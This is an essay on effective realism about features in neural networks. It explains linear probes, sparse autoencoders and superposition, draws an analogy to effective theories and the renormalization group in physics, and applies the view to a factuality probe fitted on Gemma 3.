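# Effective realism about features in neural networks

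## What a feature is and what it would mean for one to be real

Effective realism about features is a philosophical position on what researchers find inside an artificial neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable quantities, called weights, which a training process tunes until the function does its task well. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, the people who build a network usually do not know how it arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. It usually explains a network in terms of features, which are properties, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents in its internal activity. Researchers disagree about whether features exist in the network or only in their descriptions of it, and effective realism is one answer. The idea comes from the philosophy of physics,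 where Ladyman and Lorenzetti's *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology* defines it as realism about theories that have a limited range and domain of application.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, which becomes the next layer's input. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A list of three numbers can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of five thousand as a point in a space of five thousand dimensions, so researchers talk about activation space and directions within it.

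Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current lists and adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

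The axes of this space are arbitrary. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So we have no reason to expect the four-hundredth number in the list to mean anything by itself. If the model represents a property in this space, it probably does so along a direction that doesn't line up with any axis, and researchers have to find that direction.

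### Reading a direction with a probe

One way to find it is to fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version as a tool for studying the middle of a network. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input for the property of interest, and fits a formula, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives as

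$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}h_{\ell} + b_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ are the fitted weights and constant, and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.7, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0, −2) and the constant is 0.3. The score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.62 that the property is present. The weights (1, 0, −2) are the direction. High accuracy indicates that the activations contain information about the property. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

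Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe of this kind for factuality, working mainly with the 27-billion-weight version of the language model Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" the true answer as often as "no". They gave the model each question with each of the two answers attached, and recorded the residual stream after every layer as the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate true question-answer pairs from false ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. The fitted weights define a direction, and one would naturally report the result as "this direction represents factuality". A statement like this, which ties a direction or some similar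 item to a property, is a feature claim.

### Rewriting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to name and label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation of the first as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. Training, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it, makes a cost with two parts as small as possible on average over many activations. For a single activation the cost is

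$$\text{cost} = \Big\| x - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is a dictionary entry and $z_i$ is the coefficient of that entry. The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients from the activation, and its decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results. The squared term measures how far this sum is from the activation. The term with $\lambda$ adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which penalizes using many entries.

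A dictionary in three dimensions might have four entries: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (1.2, 1.7, 0.5) is close to (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which is twice (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus half of (0, 0, 1). This approximation has a squared error of 0.01, and its coefficients add up to 2.5. Adding a tenth of (0, 1, 0) removes the error but raises the sum to 2.6. If the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, then with $\lambda$ at 0.2 the loss is 0.51 with two entries and 0.52 with three, so two entries are better. With $\lambda$ at 0.05 the losses are 0.135 and 0.130, so three are better. Whether (0, 1, 0) counts as active on this input therefore depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

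Real dictionaries have far more entries than the activation has dimensions. The reason is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. As long as only one is present, a simple nonlinear readout recovers its value exactly. If all three are present in equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were there. The arrangement therefore works when features are rare, and the penalty in an SAE is based on the assumption that they are.

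### What researchers call a feature

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of object it is used for. Early work applied it to single neurons, each of which is one number in a layer's output. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers turned to directions. The word now most often refers to the dictionary entries of an SAE. In studies of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, a feature may also be a node in the circuit.

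Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a different confusion, which is that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes means what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the factuality example, the direction is the vehicle and factuality is the content. In the sense that matters for realism, a feature involves both. It is a property as the network represents it, and researchers usually identify it by its direction. Someone can accept that the direction exists and still doubt that it represents factuality, since any list of weights of the right length defines a direction.

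The best-known attempt at a definition is a few years old. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three candidates and found fault with each:

- A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat".
- A feature is a property that humans can understand. This leaves out too much, because a network that predicts protein structure might depend on a chemical regularity that no human yet grasps.
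- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

Defining features by way of larger networks makes the features of a small network depend on what some bigger network would do, which nobody can settle by examining the small one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. This definition assumes that decomposition ends somewhere, because if a finer dictionary could always split an entry further, nothing would count as a feature.

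### Realism and instrumentalism

Realism about features is the view that features belong to the network itself, whether or not anyone has looked for them, and that this makes claims about them true or false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody sees directly but which scientists posit to explain what they do see. For a realist, "this direction represents factuality" is a claim about the model that could be false even if the probe sorted every test question correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Harding that show why. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, inserting the information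 where it does not belong must be able to cause a predictable mistake. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. Some realists also hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, a view that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses as "mechanistic realism". The paper does not reject this view, but observes that a realist of this kind needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

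Instrumentalism about features treats them as tools for predicting and controlling a network, and holds that a good tool need not correspond to anything in the network's own workings. For an instrumentalist, "this direction represents factuality" means that scores along the direction separate true answers from false ones, and perhaps that pushing activations along it changes the answers in a useful way. Joshi and colleagues describe a close relative, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims to get observable outcomes right and that one may accept a theory without believing what it says about unobservable things. A constructive empiricist grants that the factuality sentence is literally true or false but declines to believe it. On this view an SAE is a good way of organising observations, and whether its entries are the model's real concepts can stay open.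 Joshi and colleagues also complain that interpretability researchers often implicitly claim to have found what is really in the model when they have only shown that a tool predicts a label. That criticism seems to apply to the factuality sentence if the only evidence for it is a probe's accuracy.

### What the factuality sentence leaves open

Before realists and instrumentalists can debate whether "this direction represents factuality," they need to specify, among other things, the layer. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out questions and a set of other prompts. One can copy the same vector to another layer, since the residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout, but a good fit at the chosen layer does not show that the vector represents factuality anywhere else.

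The inputs are missing too. Most talk of directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi and colleagues state as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} \rho_j(x)\, w_j \quad \text{for } x \sim \mathcal{D}_x$$

The activation for an input $x$ is roughly a sum of directions $w_j$, each multiplied by the degree $\rho_j(x)$ to which the input has the matching property. The condition at the end restricts the statement to inputs drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}_x$. In the factuality experiment, these were short questions about basic science or the model's own identity, at first with no conversation before them. For most of their experiments, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe after adding versions of the questions that followed an announcement that today was "opposite day", so the paper has two directions that could each be called the factuality direction.

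Probes and SAEs are both explainers, tools fitted to a network to describe its activations. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit an explainer and the inputs it is applied to. Lampinen and colleagues treat the growing length of a conversation as such a shift.

A listener also cannot tell how finely the researcher has divided the network's activity into features, which is called the scale of description. For an SAE, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty largely determine this scale. A small dictionary might have one entry for factual answers, while a larger one might have separate entries for facts about physics and facts about the model. Although Ayonrinde and Jaburi talk of particles, they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

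Whether a feature counts as recoverable also depends on how much error we tolerate, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network has a single dimension, which stores the first feature's value minus the second's. A readout that treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is right except when both occur together, because they then cancel and both seem absent. The share of each feature's variance that this readout recovers, $R^2$, is $1 - p/(1-p)$. If each feature occurs on 5% of inputs, $R^2$ is 0.947, so both features count as recoverable if we tolerate a shortfall from 1 of 0.1, but not if we tolerate only 0.05. If each occurs on 30% of inputs, $R^2$ drops to 0.57, although the network has not changed. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 0.5 however rare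 the features are, so a linear probe can do badly on a feature that another readout recovers almost perfectly.

A claim with these gaps filled in is narrower than the original, and it might be true where the original is too vague to assess. A similar situation arises in the philosophy of physics, where Chen (2023), in *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?*, contrasts naive realism with effective realism. Naive realism takes the best theories as literally true and accepts everything in them. Effective realism accepts something only if it lies within the range where the theory is valid and does not depend on arbitrary choices about how to set up the calculation. Applying this to neural networks is an analogy.

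Effective realism about features holds that a claim about a feature can be literally true of a network for a given layer, range of inputs, scale of description and margin of error. On this view, we should believe in the feature within those limits, except for any aspects that come only from arbitrary choices in fitting the explainer, and suspend judgement outside them.

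## Effective theories in physics and the realism built on them

### Heat flow along a rod

If one end of a metal rod is hotter than the other, heat flows along it, and a short formula gives the rate:

$$Q = kA\,\frac{\Delta T}{\ell}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat that flows per second, $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference between the rod's ends, $\ell$ is its length, $A$ is its cross-sectional area and $k$ is its conductivity, which depends on the material. For copper, $k$ is about 400 watts per metre per degree. A copper rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre therefore carries 4 watts when its ends differ by 100 degrees. The formula does not refer to any of the rod's nearly $10^{25}$ atoms. As Chen points out, temperature and conductivity are enough to describe how heat moves through a large object, and the jostling of individual molecules is largely irrelevant.

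The formula is inaccurate for pieces of copper thinner than about 40 nanometres, the distance an electron in copper typically travels between collisions. For a handful of atoms, it is unclear what "temperature" would mean. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, calls a theory effective if it captures what is physically relevant in a given domain. Such a theory is approximate by design, and nobody expects it to work outside its domain.

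Nothing in the heat formula indicates where it fails. We learn that from experiments, or from knowing about atoms. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, argues that effective theories in the strict sense do better, because their mathematics contains information about where their predictions will probably go wrong before anyone has tested them there. Rivat's simplest example is gravity. Newton's theory gives the acceleration of a body at distance $r$ from a mass $m$ as $Gm/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant. To turn this into an effective theory, we pick some short distance $r_0$ and allow for corrections that depend on it:

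$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{Gm}{r^2}\left(1 + a_1\frac{r_0}{r} + a_2\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 + \dots\right)$$

The numbers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are initially unknown, and physicists measure as many as they need. Suppose that they all equal 1. At a distance of $100\,r_0$, the bracket is $1 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + \dots$, or about 1.01, so ignoring every correction gives an error of about 1%. At $2\,r_0$, the bracket adds up to 2. At $r_0$, it is $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$, which has no finite sum. A physicist could therefore see that this theory becomes useless around $r_0$ without knowing Einstein's theory of gravity.

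The physicist would still have to find the size of $r_0$. Rivat notes that this usually requires measuring at larger distances and assuming that the unknown numbers are not far from 1. In this case $r_0$ is the radius to which we would have to squeeze the mass to make a black hole. For the Sun that is about 3 kilometres, and the Earth is 150 million kilometres away, so at Earth's distance the first correction is about two parts in a hundred million.

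### The cutoff and the renormalization group

Effective realists mostly discuss quantum field theories, which describe particles such as electrons as disturbances in fields that fill all of space. To calculate the probability that two particles will bounce off each other at a certain angle, a physicist adds up contributions from every way the fields could fluctuate during the collision. These fluctuations include ripples of arbitrarily short wavelength, which make the sum infinite.

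The usual remedy is to leave out all ripples shorter than some chosen length, called the cutoff. Physicists often state the cutoff as an energy, because in quantum physics shorter lengths correspond to higher energies. Methods of imposing a cutoff are called regularization schemes. One scheme replaces continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of points separated by a distance $a$, so that nothing shorter than $a$ can occur. Other schemes use a non-integer number of dimensions or add fictitious heavy particles.

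The choice of cutoff is arbitrary, so the predicted probability that two particles bounce off each other must not depend on it. Chen explains that physicists therefore let the constants in the equations, such as the mass and the strength of the interaction, vary with the cutoff in whatever way keeps the predictions fixed. These "bare" constants differ from the masses and strengths that experimenters measure, and Chen regards them as partly artefacts of the scheme.

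The renormalization group is the rule for how the constants have to change when the scale of the description changes. A striped rod gives a rough idea of how it works. Suppose that a rod consists of equally thin slices of two metals in alternation, with conductivities of 400 and 50. For a coarser description, we can merge each neighbouring pair into one slice of double thickness. If the flow of heat is steady, the merged slice has to have a conductivity $k'$ such that

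$$\frac{2}{k'} = \frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{50}$$

which makes $k'$ about 88.9. All the merged slices are alike, so merging them again gives 88.9 again, and the description has stopped changing. Now take a second rod, whose slices have conductivities of 100 and 80. Merging them also gives 88.9. Someone who measures only the heat that flows through the whole rod cannot tell which of the two rods it is.

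For quantum fields the procedure is similar, though the mathematics is much harder. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, describe one step of it. The physicist lowers the cutoff slightly, from an energy $\Lambda$ to $\Lambda'$. This divides the ripples into those that remain below the new cutoff and those in the thin band between $\Lambda'$ and $\Lambda$. The physicist adds up the effects of the band and absorbs them into new values for the constants, which leaves every prediction as it was. Repeating the step many times amounts to solving a set of equations, one for each constant $g_i$:

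$$\Lambda\,\frac{dg_i}{d\Lambda} = \beta_i(g, \Lambda)$$

The function $\beta_i$ gives the rate at which $g_i$ changes, and this rate can depend on all the other constants. The strengths that experimenters measure also depend on the energy of the experiment, and they obey equations of the same form. In an example from Chen, the rate is roughly $c$ times the square of the interaction's strength. If $c$ is 1 and the strength is 0.1 at some energy, the strength is 0.05 at an energy 22,000 times lower.

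Rosaler and Harlander distinguish two ways of understanding the cutoff. The atoms in a crystal sit on a lattice, so the spacing between them is a physical fact and the description at that spacing is special. Many physicists think of particle physics in the same way. Rosaler and Harlander suggest that particle physics may have no special cutoff, and that a theory is then a family of equivalent descriptions, one for each choice of cutoff. If they are right, we have little reason to believe in a value that belongs to only one of these descriptions.

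### Decoupling

The two striped rods had different slices but behaved the same way over long distances. Similarly, in particle physics, the details of what happens at very short distances make little difference to experiments at longer ones. Physicists call this decoupling. In the typical case, which Castellani describes, an experiment's energy $E$ is far below the energy equivalent $M$ of some heavy particle's mass. Physicists can then calculate as if the particle did not exist, because the effects they neglect are proportional to powers of $E/M$.

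Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay is an example of an effective theory. Fermi knew nothing of the W boson, the particle that physicists now believe is responsible for this decay. Its mass is equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts, while a typical decay releases around a million. The ratio of the decay energy to the mass is about $10^{-5}$, and leaving the particle out causes an error of roughly the square of that, or one part in ten billion. At energies close to 80 billion electronvolts, the ratio is no longer small and Fermi's theory fails.

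Castellani also describes the extreme case of this, a tower of effective theories with a heavy particle marking each boundary. The theory above a boundary includes the particle and the theory below leaves it out, and their constants must be chosen so that both give the same results just below the boundary. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) likewise treats each theory in the tower as an accurate account of a range of energies, and adds that the renormalization group can take us from the description at the upper end of that range to the description at the lower end. The theories are thus largely independent in practice, but still connected.

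Because of decoupling, a theory that works at the energies we can reach is fairly safe from whatever physicists discover at higher ones, but its success is also weak evidence about what happens there. Chen argues that two theories can be practically indistinguishable in every experiment we can do and still differ greatly beyond the reach of those experiments, so we should be agnostic about what lies there. This applies even to the general framework of quantum field theory. Chen cites Steven Weinberg's result that, given one other plausible assumption, any quantum theory that obeys special relativity at low energies will look like a quantum field theory at those energies. We would therefore expect quantum field theories to work well at accessible energies even if a quite different kind of theory held at higher ones.

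### Stanford's demand

Butterfield (2026), in *Renormalisation and Realism*, states the core of scientific realism as the view that we should believe the claims of well-confirmed theories, including those about things nobody can observe. The best-known argument against it is that many successful past theories turned out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel developed a very successful theory of light as a vibration in an invisible medium, the ether, but physicists later abandoned the idea of the ether.

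Votsis's *The Prospective Stance in Realism* summarizes the standard reply, which is that when scientists replace a theory, they discard only the parts that did not contribute to its success. The parts that produced the successful predictions reappear in the next theory. Realists who take this view are called selective realists because they believe only some parts of a theory.

We can identify the useful parts of a theory much more easily after it has been replaced. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford has long pressed this point, and in a 2006 book he demanded a criterion we can apply now to tell which parts of our own theories we can safely regard as accurate. Chen illustrates the difficulty with Fresnel, who would have needed some way to tell that the ether was dispensable when it seemed to have an explanatory role. In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford adds that we can't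 draw a simple rule from history, since the equations survived in some cases and the entities or the causal account in others. He agrees with selective realists that there must be some reason why a successful theory works, but doubts that we are generally in a position to know that reason in a particular case.

### Williams's argument

Porter Williams (2017) argues in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* that effective quantum field theories offer a way to meet this demand. He criticizes the common practice of interpreting a physical theory by asking what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect and at every length. Effective theories do badly by this standard because nobody believes what they imply about distances below the cutoff, and some philosophers have concluded that they are unfit for interpretation. Butterfield objects that this version of the standard is a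 straw man. Williams proposes asking instead what the world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true.

The argument is spread over several examples, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

1. The mathematics of an effective quantum field theory includes a length below which the theory is unreliable. We should not believe what it implies about anything shorter.
2. Above that length, we should believe in whatever is robust, meaning that we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways.
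3. The renormalization group lets us check for robustness. We can change the cutoff, or the method of imposing it, or add hypothetical particles at short distances, and calculate what remains the same at longer ones.
4. Whatever remains the same, and also contributes to the theory's successful predictions, is a candidate for belief. Whatever varies with our choices is an artefact of the mathematics.

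Step 2 comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. To illustrate it, Williams uses Jean Perrin's case for the existence of molecules in the early twentieth century, when some scientists still considered them a convenient fiction. Perrin measured how many molecules there are in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. This number, now known as Avogadro's number, is about $6 \times 10^{23}$. He measured it in very different ways, for example by tracking how tiny grains jitter in a liquid and by counting how the grains thin out with height. The results agreed, even though the methods depend on different physics and have different sources of error. This would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no molecules, so Perrin concluded that molecules were real.

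Effective theories help with steps 1 and 3. A selective realist might have no idea where some other kind of theory stops working, or which of its parts are only mathematical conveniences. With an effective quantum field theory, physicists can investigate both questions by calculation, without waiting for the next theory.

### What happens to a lattice at longer distances

Williams's main example of such a calculation concerns the lattice. According to special relativity, the laws of physics stay the same if we rotate everything through any angle. A lattice does not have this symmetry. For example, a square grid fits onto itself if we turn it by 90 degrees, but not by 30. So a theory on a lattice contradicts relativity at short distances, and it would be false for that reason alone if we took it as a complete description of the world.

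Williams considers a simple field on a four-dimensional lattice with spacing $a$. All the equations of the theory follow from one expression, called the action, which is a sum of many terms. Some terms respect the symmetries of relativity and some violate them. Each term that violates them contains a positive power of $a$ as a factor. If we now use the renormalization group to work out what the theory looks like at some longer distance $L$, the effect of each of these terms shrinks in proportion to

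$$\left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^p$$

where $p$ is a positive whole number that depends on the term. For illustration, Williams sets $a$ to $10^{-35}$ metres, which is about the length at which physicists expect quantum field theory itself to fail because of gravity. For $L$ he takes $10^{-15}$ metres, roughly the size of a proton. Then $a/L$ is $10^{-20}$, and the terms shrink by a factor of $(10^{-20})^p$. For $p = 1$ this is one part in a hundred billion billion, and for $p = 2$ it is $10^{-40}$. No experiment could detect effects of that size, so at the distances where we have reason to trust the theory, it obeys relativity for all practical purposes.

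The result depends on the gap between the two lengths. If $a$ were $10^{-16}$ metres, $a/L$ would be 0.1, and a term with $p = 1$ would still have a tenth of its original effect. The result also depends on the kind of field. Williams chose a simple field whose interactions become weaker at long distances, which keeps the calculation manageable. Interactions between quarks become stronger at long distances, so physicists have to rely on computers for those calculations.

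The example is relevant to an objection by Doreen Fraser, one of the philosophers who consider effective theories unfit for interpretation. Fraser argued that imposing a cutoff changes a theory's content at every distance, even long ones. This is literally true, since the terms that violate relativity never vanish completely while $a$ is above zero. But a realist who claims only approximate truth can accept an error of one part in $10^{20}$, and Williams concludes that we can disregard the lattice without giving up what the theory implies about longer distances.

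### Fifteen particles too many

Williams's other lattice example shows more clearly how a theory can seem to imply that something exists when it does not, because it is about particles, which are less abstract than terms that violate a symmetry.

Electrons and quarks belong to a class of particles called fermions. If a physicist puts a theory of a single fermion on a four-dimensional lattice in the most straightforward way, the resulting theory describes 16 fermions. The 15 extra ones, called mirror fermions, come from the way slopes are estimated on a lattice. The theory's equations depend on how steeply the field rises or falls at each point, which we estimate by comparing the values at the two neighbouring points, one on each side. If the field has the same value everywhere, the two values are equal and the estimated slope is zero, as it should be. But if the field alternates between +1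 and −1 from one point to the next, the two values are also equal, so the estimate is again zero, although the field is changing as fast as it can. The alternating wave therefore behaves like a smooth one in the lattice theory and appears as another particle. In each of the four dimensions the field can be either smooth or alternating, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

Physicists have known about this for a long time and have several methods of dealing with it. After applying one of them, they can write the action as

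$$S_{\text{lattice}} = S_{\text{continuum}} + a^p\,S_{\text{mirror}}$$

The first part on the right contains the fermion they wanted to describe and does not depend on $a$. The mirror fermions are all in the second part, which shrinks with the spacing, and they do not affect the real fermion's behaviour.

Someone who believed everything in the lattice theory would have to accept 16 kinds of fermion. Williams gives three reasons not to believe in the extra 15. First, they belong to the physics at the scale of the cutoff, where the theory is unreliable. Second, they depend on arbitrary choices, since each lattice method produces them in a different form and a scheme without a lattice does not produce them at all. The original fermion is the same whichever method the physicist uses. Third, the extra fermions contribute nothing to the theory's successful predictions.

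Agreement between lattice methods proves less than the agreement in Perrin's case. Perrin compared independent measurements, whereas the lattice methods are different ways of calculating with what is supposed to be the same theory. If they agree on a result, the result does not come from the lattice, but the whole theory could still be wrong. The evidence that it is right has to come from experiments. Williams accepts this and says it is important for this sort of realism that a theory has many empirical applications.

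### Quarks, hadrons and existence at a scale

So far Williams has used the argument to remove things from the list of what exists, but Williams also uses it to add some. The example is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. At very short distances, the theory describes quarks and the gluons that carry the force between them. These particles interact fairly weakly at that scale, so physicists can explain what happens in terms of individual quarks and gluons.

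The interaction becomes stronger as the distance grows. Beyond about $10^{-15}$ metres it is so strong that quarks and gluons never occur separately, but only in combinations called hadrons, such as protons and neutrons. This is known as confinement. With enough energy, we can separate the parts of an ordinary composite object, such as the proton and electron in a hydrogen atom, and study each by itself. According to quantum chromodynamics, no amount of energy will do this for two quarks.

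Williams argues that a list of what exists should include hadrons, not only the quarks and gluons that make them up. Without hadrons, the theory could not explain much of what physicists use it for. Experimenters prepare beams of hadrons, and their detectors mostly register hadrons after a collision. It would be hopelessly complicated to explain how two protons scatter, or how atoms bind into molecules, in terms of individual quarks, and the explanation would not help anyone understand the result. Hadrons also have properties of their own, such as having no overall colour, a type of charge that quarks and gluons carry.

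This is partly an argument about what human beings can understand, and some readers will think that what exists should not depend on that. Williams answers that physical law sets the limit at $10^{-15}$ metres, not our abilities. He also allows that the behaviour of hadrons is related to quarks. Quarks and gluons still best explain some properties of hadrons, such as their masses, and physicists can derive confinement from the underlying theory, at least by the usual standards of physics.

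Williams concludes that we should believe in hadrons as well as quarks and gluons, each at the distances where they contribute to explanations. Ladyman and Lorenzetti defend a more general thesis, the scale relativity of ontology, on which any claim about what exists is relative to a scale. For example, they hold that mountains exist at the scale of everyday objects but not at the quantum scale. One can accept Williams's conclusion about hadrons without accepting this thesis, because his conclusion requires only that a list of what exists include things at more than one scale.

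### Chen's two conditions

We can now state the two requirements in Chen's definition of effective realism more exactly. An entity, property or relation in an effective theory is robust only if it lies within the theory's scope of validity (the validity condition) and is invariant under different regularization schemes, or different methods in general (the invariance condition). The scope of validity can have both an upper and a lower limit. Quantum chromodynamics in terms of individual quarks fails at very high energies, where some unknown theory takes over, and is also the wrong description at low energies, where physicists need to describe systems in terms of hadrons.

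Mirror fermions fail both conditions, so they don't show why we need two. The bare constants show what the invariance condition adds. They appear in the equations that physicists use to predict experiments well inside the theory's range, but their values change with the cutoff, so we should not take them for properties of the world. An example from Rivat shows how strict the validity condition is. Physicists usually describe a quantum field as having a value at every point of space, even when they impose the cutoff smoothly, without a lattice. But that is a claim about arbitrarily short distances, where the theory is unreliable. Rivat concludes that we cannot commit ourselves to a continuous field in the strict sense, though the theory may still accurately describe patterns larger than the cutoff length.

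Chen presents the conditions as necessary and leaves open whether they are jointly sufficient. There is some reason to doubt that they are. For example, we could multiply the temperature at the middle of the copper rod by the rod's length. The result is within the scope of the heat formula and does not depend on how finely we slice the rod, yet hardly anyone would count it among the theory's discoveries. Chen mentions that James Fraser, another defender of effective realism, has suggested a stricter test, on which the only robust items in a quantum field theory are its correlation functions. These quantities describe how the values of the field at different points vary together, and physicists can derive all the relevant observations from them.

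Even as necessary conditions, they partly meet Stanford's demand. A physicist can check today whether a particle disappears when the lattice does, without knowing what the next theory will be. Fresnel had no such test for the ether. The validity condition also protects the theory against later discoveries, because decoupling makes it unlikely that new physics at high energies will overturn what the theory implies within its scope. This protection is only as good as the estimate of that scope, which depends on measurements and on assumptions about the unknown constants. Whether this view deserves the name realism is disputed. Ladyman and Lorenzetti report that critics see little difference between it and merely using the theory where it works.

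Chen's conditions also use the vocabulary of quantum field theory, and most sciences have no cutoff or renormalization group. Chen sees two reasonable responses. One is to treat each science separately without expecting a general recipe, as James Fraser does. The other is to extend effective realism to any theory with a known scope of validity and perhaps a counterpart to a regularization scheme. For the invariance condition to apply, this counterpart would have to be an arbitrary choice that investigators could make differently, so that they could check which results stay the same.

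## What effective realism says about features

### A feature claim in full

We can write a complete feature claim as a schema, a sentence with gaps for the details that "this direction represents factuality" leaves out:

*In model $M$, direction $v$ at layer $l$ represents property $C$, within error $e$ on measure $m$, for inputs from $D$ and interventions from $I$, at scale of description $s$.*

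An intervention is a change a researcher makes to the activations while the network runs, such as adding a multiple of $v$ to them. The layer, inputs, interventions and scale of description make up the claim's regime. Several researchers have insisted on one or another of these conditions, but nobody seems to have combined them all into a statement of effective realism about features, so the schema is a reconstruction.

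For the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found, we can fill the gaps like this:

| Gap | Entry for the factuality direction |
|---|---|
| $M$ | Gemma 3, the 27-billion-weight version trained to follow instructions |
| $v$ | the weights of a logistic regression fitted to general questions, with and without the "opposite day" announcement |
| $l$ | the layer where the probe did best, at the word "Yes" or "No" |
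| $C$ | whether the answer is factually correct |
| $m$ | the share of held-out answers that the probe classifies correctly |
| $e$ | at most 10% wrong |
| $D$ | yes/no questions about basic science or the model's identity, with no earlier conversation or after the "opposite day" exchange |
| $I$ | none |
| $s$ | factuality as a single property, not divided by subject |

The entry for $l$ includes a word because a transformer has a separate list of activations for every token. The entry for $s$ comes from the labels. If someone had labelled the science questions and the identity questions separately, they would have fitted two directions.

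The choice of measure can decide whether a claim is true. Lampinen and colleagues mostly report a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ is the false one. Suppose there are only two questions. On the first, the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2. On the second, they score −1 and 1. If we count a positive score as "factual", the probe is right about both answers to the first question and wrong about both answers to the second, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the margin is 5 − 2 = 3, which is positive and makes the probe seem to work. The table therefore uses accuracy. The 10% comes from another of their experiments, in which they kept only the probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly.

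The entry for $I$ is "none" because Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations when the answer was already in the text. They acknowledge that this leaves no straightforward way to check what the activations cause. This makes the word "represents" hard to justify, since two of Harding's three conditions concern what the information causes. Williams and colleagues similarly describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that everything researchers call a feature is a unit one can intervene on. Without interventions, we can claim only that the direction carries information about factuality. Lampinen and colleagues did push activations along a direction in other experiments, but they had fitted that direction at the token before the answer, so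 it would need a separate claim.

The property is also harder to specify than it looks. Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the probe using only questions with no conversation before them, and it cleanly separated factual from false answers to new questions of the same kind. But after the "opposite day" exchange, in which the user asks for reversed answers and the model gives some, the probe scored the false answers higher. They suggest that the direction may have tracked which answer the model considers the correct response. That is normally the factual answer, so we could not have determined which of the two properties the direction represents by testing only normal questions.

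### Chen's conditions applied to features

Under Chen's validity condition, a researcher may assert a claim about a feature only inside the claim's regime. Under the invariance condition, the claim must hold regardless of any choice that has nothing to do with the model $M$. Such choices include the seed that sets the random starting point for training an SAE, the choice of test questions, and which of several suitable fitting methods the researcher uses.

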